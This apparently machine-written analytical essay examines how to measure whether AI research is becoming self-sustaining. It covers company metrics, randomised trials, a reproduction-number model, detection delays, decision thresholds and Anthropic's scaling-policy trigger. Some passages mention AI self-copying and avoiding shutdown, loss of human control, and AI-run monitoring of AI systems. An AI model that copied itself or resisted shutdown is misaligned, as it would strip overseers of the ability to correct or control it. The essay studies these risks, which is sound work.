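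One of the best questions that collaboration found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would change their minds if they saw such abilities demonstrated, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without them. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak, though people discuss these topics far more. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, questions about scores on day-long tasks were also weak, and a question about success in month-long research projects was stronger.

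### Candidate measurements

The table lists measurements that researchers have proposed or that follow from their models, with the results each side should expect. The last column shows whether each measurement bears on the pace of progress, AI's share in causing it, or its ability to sustain itself.

| What to observe | If progress is self-sustaining | If progress is ordinary | Question it bears on |
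|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Keeps falling faster, even if inputs stop growing | Falls faster only while inputs surge | Pace |
| Share of research spending that goes on AI | Rises | Rises | None directly |
| Research by AI alone, by people alone and by mixed teams | AI alone catches up on open-ended work | Mixed teams stay well ahead | Cause |
| Strength of the feedback loop, from company records | Passes 1 | Stays below 1 | Self-sustainment |
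| Gain that each improvement passes on to the next models | Outweighs the growing difficulty of research | Falls short of it | Self-sustainment |
| National productivity growth and capital's share of income | Both eventually climb | Both stay near past trends | None directly |
| Output of teams that receive a better model by lot | Roughly doubles for a model five ECI points better | Rises by less than a fifth | Cause, and part of self-sustainment |
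| Progress with staff and computing power frozen | Each doubling comes sooner than the last | Each doubling takes longer | Self-sustainment |

### What companies could report

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three things above all: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances. These would let outsiders estimate

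strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms

Progress sustains itself when this product is above 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they take both to be growing about threefold a year. They put the last term at 6.5, meaning the ECI rises 6.5 points each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. These values give their threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity per ECI point (1 ÷ 6.5).

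The result depends heavily on figures that only the companies know. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, counting every stage of training, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%. The 9% derived from Anthropic's staff survey would then exceed the threshold, but the 6% implied by Kwa's estimate would not. Reliable figures on algorithms and effort could therefore shift people on both sides without an experiment.

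The estimate has two weaknesses. Dividing one growth rate by the other is accurate only while algorithms improve at a steady rate, so the estimate becomes less reliable when progress starts to accelerate. The method also weights each input by its share of spending, which assumes that companies spend where returns are highest. A company that expects an intelligence explosion may spend heavily on AI agents for that reason, and its belief would then enter the calculation as evidence.

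Companies might also refuse to publish the figures. Cunningham and colleagues think their requests are feasible. But Chan and colleagues, who propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research, rate data on how companies use their computing power as highly sensitive, because it would reveal the companies' resources and productivity to rivals. They suggest that governments collect such data confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would have to trust a summary, as they do with METR's redacted report.

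An alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If extra researchers alone would help very little, computing power is a bottleneck that automated researchers would also face. The answers would be opinions, with the same faults as staff surveys, but managers at several companies could give them within weeks.

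Some of Chan and colleagues' measures are easy to collect but separate the two views poorly. Chan and colleagues expect automation to raise the share of research spending that goes to computing power, and the share of computing power used to run AI internally. Defenders of the ordinary-progress view expect the same, because they think growing inputs drive progress. The share of spending could also rise because chips became more expensive, training runs grew or the company wasted money. Headcount also separates the views poorly. Researchers may become more valuable until the last parts of their work are automated, so a company could automate a great deal while hiring more people.

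The amount of computing power needed to reach a fixed score is a better measure of pace. Chan and colleagues warn that it can't show why efficiency improved, and that reaching an old score with less computing power is not the same as raising the best possible score. If a company chose its own test, it could also improve its figure by picking one that suited its latest methods.

They also propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as mixed teams on long, open-ended projects, it would be hard to maintain that AI lacks research judgement. The main difficulty is choosing the tasks. Well-defined problems favour AI alone and vague ones favour teams, so whoever picks the tasks can largely determine the result. The two sides could avoid this by each choosing half of the tasks.

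Many of the 14 measures show only what has already happened, and progress may not track them smoothly. If people were still needed for one crucial step, such as setting the direction of research, the measures could show extensive automation with little acceleration. Automating that step might speed up progress greatly while barely changing the measures. Companies could also understate automation for fear of regulation, so Chan and colleagues want outside organisations to check or collect the data.

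### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by how many people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (a × χ) / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next models, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the combined value is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, while below 1 its effect fades.

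If capability is measured on a logarithmic scale of algorithmic efficiency, the reproduction number passes 1 exactly when the feedback elasticity does. In the earlier invented example, past discoveries contributed 0.4 to the elasticity, so σ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An AI loop of 0.36 then gives a reproduction number of 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. Suppose a is 0.72 and the company loses half the benefit because its reviewers can't keep up. If it fixed the bottleneck and kept 90% of the benefit, the reproduction number would rise to 1.08. Progress would have become self-sustaining without any improvement in the models, so no benchmark would show the change.

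Burtsev's model also shows how long the change could stay hidden. If τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research, the extra gain from it can't grow faster than

ln(reproduction number) / τ

however much research the company does. With a reproduction number of 1.08 and a delay of six months, the extra gain would need at least four and a half years to double. With 1.5, it could double in about ten months. Since a company can also progress fast simply by spending more, Burtsev says that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

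Measuring the reproduction number would be the most direct test, but nobody can do that yet. Burtsev acknowledges that no direct estimates exist for several of his key quantities, and he chose values to illustrate different outcomes. Estimates of the fraction χ would be especially easy to slant, since company staff would have to judge which advances owed something to AI and which reached the next model. In Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between companies can sustain each other even if every company's own number is below 1, so an accurate measurement at Anthropic alone could lead to the wrong conclusion about the industry.

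### Watching the whole economy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth can accelerate without limit if computing can easily replace other inputs. Productivity growth would then speed up, and an ever larger share of national income would go to the owners of capital rather than workers. He judged from the data he had that no singularity was near.

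Governments already publish these figures, and they are the hardest evidence here for AI companies to manipulate. But they concern AI's effect on the economy, not on its own development. Someone who expects the acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which is confined to easily checked work, would not be troubled by flat national figures. Strong growth would not settle the matter either, because AI could spread widely through the economy while its own development still depended on growing inputs.

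### Experiments inside research teams

Most trials of AI assistants compare people who have AI with people who do not, but the feedback loop depends on how much more a better model helps. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A company could randomly choose which teams get its new model first, while the others keep the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that drove many developers and tasks out of METR's second trial. The company would lose little because every team would eventually get the new model.

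The predictions are far enough apart to test. At the threshold of 15% per ECI point, a model five points better would roughly double a team's research output. Naam's claim implies 1.5% to 3% per point, so the same model would raise output by only 8% to 16%. An increase of about half, or 9% per point, would not settle the dispute until companies also published their return to research, which determines the threshold.

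Measuring research output is the hard part. Counting code would repeat the faults of earlier studies, so outside researchers could grade each team's results without knowing which model it had used. Teams also share code and ideas, so the new model's benefits would spread to teams using the older one and make the new model look less useful. Registering the design with an outside body first would make it much harder for a company to bias the trial by choosing convenient teams or announcing only good results.

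The trial would show how much AI helps but not whether computing power limits that help. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both labour and computing power for experiments. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of the extra people.

### Holding computing power fixed

Given the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, the most direct test would be to freeze a project's staff and computing power, let each improved model help build the next, and time the doublings in algorithmic efficiency. If the first doubling took eight months, the third would take about seven months with a feedback elasticity of 1.1, or about eleven with the earlier value of 0.76. These figures are invented, but they show that researchers might need two years or more to get a clear answer.

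Leading companies are unlikely to freeze their main research for that long, so a smaller project would have to stand in for it. METR has run a similar but much more limited experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and its gains diminished much more slowly. This favours the ordinary-progress view, but the agents' curve comes from a single run, and it shows the effect of spending more on the same model to run the agents, not of using a better one.

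A freeze could also fail for a reason unrelated to AI's ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the largest training runs have improved about 2.5-fold a year, but those for small runs only 1.5-fold. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough computing power to use it, so progress would stop even if the automated researchers were excellent. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because their computing budgets kept growing. With a fixed budget, they or their AI systems might look for algorithms that improve small runs, as university groups already do.

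Either side could use this uncertainty to dismiss a result. If progress slowed, a believer could say that the researchers had not had time to change direction. If it sped up, a sceptic could say that the researchers had found a stock of easy improvements that everyone else had neglected. Before starting, the two sides would have to agree how long the freeze must last and how many doublings in a row must each come faster than the last.

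### Testing forecasters who might be bluffing

So far the two sides have stated honest probabilities, but some forecasters may care more about their reputation than about the truth. Pomatto and colleagues showed that a tester can expose them only if experts must give forecasts for which the merging of opinions holds, and their proofs explain why. Suppose experts forecast an endless sequence of yes/no results, and the tester designs a test that an honest expert expects to pass 95% of the time.

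If experts face no such restriction, the proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. For any way nature might produce the results, the correct forecast would pass 95% of the time. A theorem about such games then implies that the bluffer can choose at random from a set of forecasts in a way that passes about as often, whatever nature does.

Under the restriction, an expert's probabilities for finite stretches of the future closely approximate everything the expert believes about the infinite future. The tester can pick one sequence, such as an unbroken run of yeses, and reject any forecast that gave the run so far less than a 5% chance. A forecast of a 50% chance of yes each time would fail after five yeses, and a forecast of 90% would fail after 29. If the run continued, a bluffer choosing among any finite number of forecasts would eventually fail whichever one they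 chose.

This guarantee means only that some results would expose the bluffer, who would pass if the run of yeses never came. Pomatto and colleagues prove that, for this broad class of forecasts and any test that is fair to honest experts, a bluffer can pass on more than a negligible set of results.

These theorems concern infinite sequences, while AI forecasters make only a handful of predictions, so they don't imply that those forecasters are bluffing or impossible to test. But the condition on forecasts still matters in practice. A forecast of how long the third doubling will take with staff and computing power held fixed can turn out wrong, whereas a forecast that AI progress will become self-sustaining "soon", or that diminishing returns will slow it "eventually", never can, because it doesn't commit to any particular period.

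## Could agreement come too late to act on?

An experiment that freezes a project's staff and computing power might take two years or more to show whether AI progress sustains itself. Companies and governments may have to decide what to do about AI research before then, so how quickly people change their minds matters as well as whether they eventually agree.

### How long two observers stay apart

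Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress really is becoming self-sustaining and that each month brings independent evidence of this with a Bayes factor of 1.5. One observer initially gives this a 30% probability and another gives it 1%.

| Months of evidence | Starts at 30% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 59% | 3% |
| 6 | 83% | 10% |
| 9 | 94% | 28% |
| 12 | 98% | 57% |

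The observer who starts at 30% passes 50% after 3 months, and the one who starts at 1% passes it after 12. A small prior delays learning less than people might expect, but the second observer reaches any given level of confidence about nine months after the first. Their starting odds differ by a factor of 42, and a monthly Bayes factor of 1.5 takes about nine months to make up that difference. The lag would be between three and four months with a monthly Bayes factor of 3, and nearly two years with one of 1.2.

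Whether nine months matters depends on how fast AI develops. After METR's report in November, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If they are right, an observer who needs a year of evidence could be convinced only after the most important decisions had been made.

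If full automation is far enough away, a delay in reaching agreement hardly matters. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves time for even a very skeptical observer to be persuaded. Economists argued about computers for 13 years, but no decision as urgent depended on the answer.

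If AI progress speeds up sharply, the evidence should also get stronger faster, because the two views' predictions diverge sooner. But people still have to collect, check and publish that evidence, and those steps may not speed up.

### Delays before the evidence arrives

METR dates the change in Anthropic's pace to October 2025. Nobody could have measured it that month, because researchers need several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. METR published its assessment in early November 2026, about 13 months after the change. If the pace doubled, Anthropic made as much progress in those 13 months as it would have made in 26 months at its old pace.

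Anthropic could see its own data earlier, but it also had trouble recognising the change. On 26 October the company warned prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had been late to identify one in the past, as Zinner found by comparing the two filings.

Arranging access also takes time. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that Anthropic shared more than METR had expected, though not everything. In his reply to METR's report, McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. He thinks METR's work shows why evaluators with permanent access are a good idea. They would not have to negotiate access for each study, but they would still have to write up and publish their findings. METR published its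 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended on 16 March.

If each month's evidence in the invented example were published three months late, the observer who starts at 1% would reach even odds in month 15 instead of month 12. An employee with the same prior who saw the evidence as it came in would still reach even odds in month 12.

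### False alarms and late detection

Analysts could raise the alarm sooner by demanding less evidence, but they would then raise more false alarms. Statisticians first met this trade-off in factories, where an inspector who reacts to every bad batch keeps stopping a sound machine, and one who waits for certainty lets a faulty one run. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that inspectors still use. Applied to AI, it would have an analyst keep a running total of the evidence that the pace has changed:

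new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + ln(this month's Bayes factor)]

The analyst raises the alarm when the total reaches a limit, h. Resetting to zero stops years of ordinary results from hiding a recent change. False alarms come at least e^h months apart on average. After a real change, the number of months until the alarm is roughly h divided by the average logarithm of the monthly Bayes factor. The table applies these two rules to evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.5 a month.

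| False alarms no more often than | Approximate delay in detecting a real change |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 6 months |
| Once in 10 years | 12 months |
| Once in 100 years | 17 months |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays detection by nearly six more months. Only better evidence reduces both false alarms and delay. With a monthly Bayes factor of 3, an analyst who accepted one false alarm in 10 years would detect the change in about four months instead of 12. This is a good reason to want measurements that change early. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR recommended that the company publish more such leading indicators alongside its staff survey.

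The method detects a change of pace, whatever its cause. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster trend to companies using a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and expects the effect to fade once that share is large. If this explanation is correct, an alarm based on that trend would have correctly detected the faster pace but falsely indicated that AI research was speeding itself up.

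### Acting without agreeing

People don't have to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. Suppose that failing to act costs 20 times as much as acting needlessly, which is again an invented figure. Someone who gives the danger a probability p should act if

p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1

This holds whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A person at 10% and a person at 70% should therefore both act, although they disagree about how likely the danger is. The observer who starts at 1% would pass this threshold after four months of evidence, but would need 12 months to think the danger more likely than not.

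Some of the milder proposals already have support from both sides of the disagreement. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, sees almost no evidence of strong recursion and opposes banning the use of AI in AI research. But he supports requiring the largest companies to host outside evaluators, publish worrying incidents and undergo safety audits, and he wants laws that keep people in control of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor. On 30 November 2026 he also asked Congress for embedded evaluators and disclosure of serious incidents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People with such different forecasts can support these measures because the burden is small compared with that of a pause.

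Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, and equally bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

### When it pays to wait

The choice is harder if people can also wait. Suppose a decisive test will finish in six months and the action is irreversible. Waiting avoids acting needlessly, but if the danger is real, there is some chance q that the result will come too late.

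For the person at 10%, acting now has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × q × 20 = 2q, so waiting is better if q is below 45%. For the person at 70%, the expected losses are 0.3 and 14q, so waiting is better only if q is below about 2%. Both agree that acting is better than never acting, but they could still argue for the whole six months about whether to act now.

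Amodei once made a version of the case for waiting. He explains that Anthropic feared laws written too early would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important risks. In 2025 the company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write better rules. This approach makes sense when a law is hard to repeal and the danger is some way off. The argument weakens as q rises, because losing control of AI would be even harder to reverse than a bad law.

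### What a pause would cost

The factor of 20 favours action, but sceptics have good reasons to dispute it. Ball argues that better AI could bring a revolution in medicine, new materials and safer software, and that every leading company relies on AI for its safety work, including monitoring other AI systems. A long pause would delay all of this, and the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment would also be irreversible.

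A pause would also cost the companies money. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly, that is about $17 billion every 90 days. Anthropic would still owe this money during a pause, but it could use the chips to serve customers, so its loss would be smaller.

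A pause might also fail to prevent the danger. Freedom Bunker points out that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies, and quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam's worry about who would oversee the regulator. Anthropic shared some of this doubt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the company's original listing document as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, except by admitting outside evaluators.

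Suppose a pause by one company would avert only a tenth of the loss, because its rivals would carry on. The factor of 20 then shrinks to 2, and the threshold for pausing rises from 5% to 33%. The person at 70% would still pause and the person at 10% would not. Any factor between about 0.4 and 9 would lead these two people to different decisions, so their disagreement about AI matters again for costly measures.

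### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin warned against relying on what he called spurious unanimity, in which people want the same thing because differences in their beliefs cancel out differences in their interests.

Suppose a safety campaigner and a company director negotiate a law that limits how fast AI may improve itself and, in exchange, exempts companies from other safety rules. If progress becomes self-sustaining, the limit protects the public and costs the company a lot. If progress stays ordinary, the limit never applies and the company still benefits from its exemption. The campaigner puts the probability of self-sustaining progress at 80%, and the director puts it at 20%. The payoffs in the table are invented.

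| | If progress is self-sustaining | If progress is ordinary | Expected payoff on own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | +1 | −2 | +0.4 |
| Director | −2 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Both together | −1 | −1 | |

Both support the law, even though it leaves them worse off in total whichever of them is right. The campaigner should support it only if she thinks self-sustaining progress is more than two-thirds likely, and the director only if he thinks it is less than one-third likely, so they would not both support it if they agreed on the probability. Mongin argued that unanimous support of this kind gives society no good reason to adopt a policy.

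The agreement between people at 10% and 70% doesn't have this weakness. Both have the same stakes, and any compromise between their beliefs would still be above the 5% threshold. A quick way to check an agreement about AI policy is therefore to ask whether both sides would still support it if they swapped beliefs.

### A trigger agreed in advance

People who expect to disagree about future evidence can try to agree beforehand on what would count as a reason to act. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published plan for managing the risks of its models. Zinner describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. Either one model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" that its pace of progress has doubled from its baseline. The policy distinguishes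 this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which by Greenblatt's rule would speed up research much less.

For the second route, several other things must also be true:

- The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
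- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The company and METR then took the following positions during 2026.

| Date | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Not met; the acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's listing document, first amendment | May be met "imminently" |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly met by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean against this |
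| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's listing document, second amendment | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

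### How the argument moved to the trigger

METR and Anthropic disagreed only slightly about the facts in July. METR's factor of 1.97 was 1.5% below the threshold, and METR said the true figure for its later estimate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3. Measurements this imprecise can't show which side of the threshold the company was on, so the answer depends on how people read the policy.

One dispute concerns the baseline. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had sped up its progress in 2025. Suppose these causes raised the pace 1.5-fold for long enough to count as "extended" progress. Anthropic would then need three times its early-2025 pace to meet the threshold, and METR's twofold estimate would fall well short. Someone who thinks the faster period was too short to count would use the older baseline and conclude that Anthropic had met the threshold.

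The question of how much of the speedup must come from AI raises a similar problem. METR's figures imply a doubling overall but a speedup of only about 1.67 times from AI alone. That satisfies a rule that asks for a doubling in which AI plays a substantial part, but not a reader who takes the threshold's name, which Ball quotes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", to mean that AI must have caused the whole doubling.

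The requirement that the trend lead to greater acceleration brings back the original dispute. Naam, who doubts that the speedup will feed on itself, could accept every measurement and still deny that the company has met its threshold, while Davidson could conclude from the same measurements that it has. A trigger meant to avoid this dispute works only if its terms don't depend on which of them is right.

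The word "expect" lets the company act before slow indicators confirm a doubling, which anyone worried about late detection should want. But Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR says the redactions kept it from discussing material that included forecasts for future models. So even outsiders who agree with the determination can't check the reason for it.

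### What meeting the trigger changes

Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to stop when it meets the threshold. The company plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and strengthen its security and testing. On 10 November it said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

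Companies can also rewrite a trigger as it approaches. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including the tests that would give early warning, before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released a model needing the third level in May 2025 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and said that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company loosened its commitments again in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports Anthropic's view that the earlier approach had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged other companies to write similar policies, but had not created a consensus about how risky particular models were. He describes the new version as a plan that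 the company can change at any time.

Amodei's November essay contains a rule that depends much less on anyone's view of acceleration. According to Freedom Bunker, when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting it work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a 90-day wait lengthened the cycle in Burtsev's model from six months to nine, an AI research loop with a reproduction number of 1.5 would take at least 15 months, instead of 10, to double its extra gain.

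A wait also gives people time to learn about the model. In the invented example, 14 days of evidence have a Bayes factor of about 1.2, and 90 days about 3.4. Freedom Bunker objects that the wait would be a large share of any company's lead, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rule also needs someone to judge whether a model advances the frontier. Anthropic now makes that judgement itself, while under Amodei's proposal a qualified agency could extend the wait.
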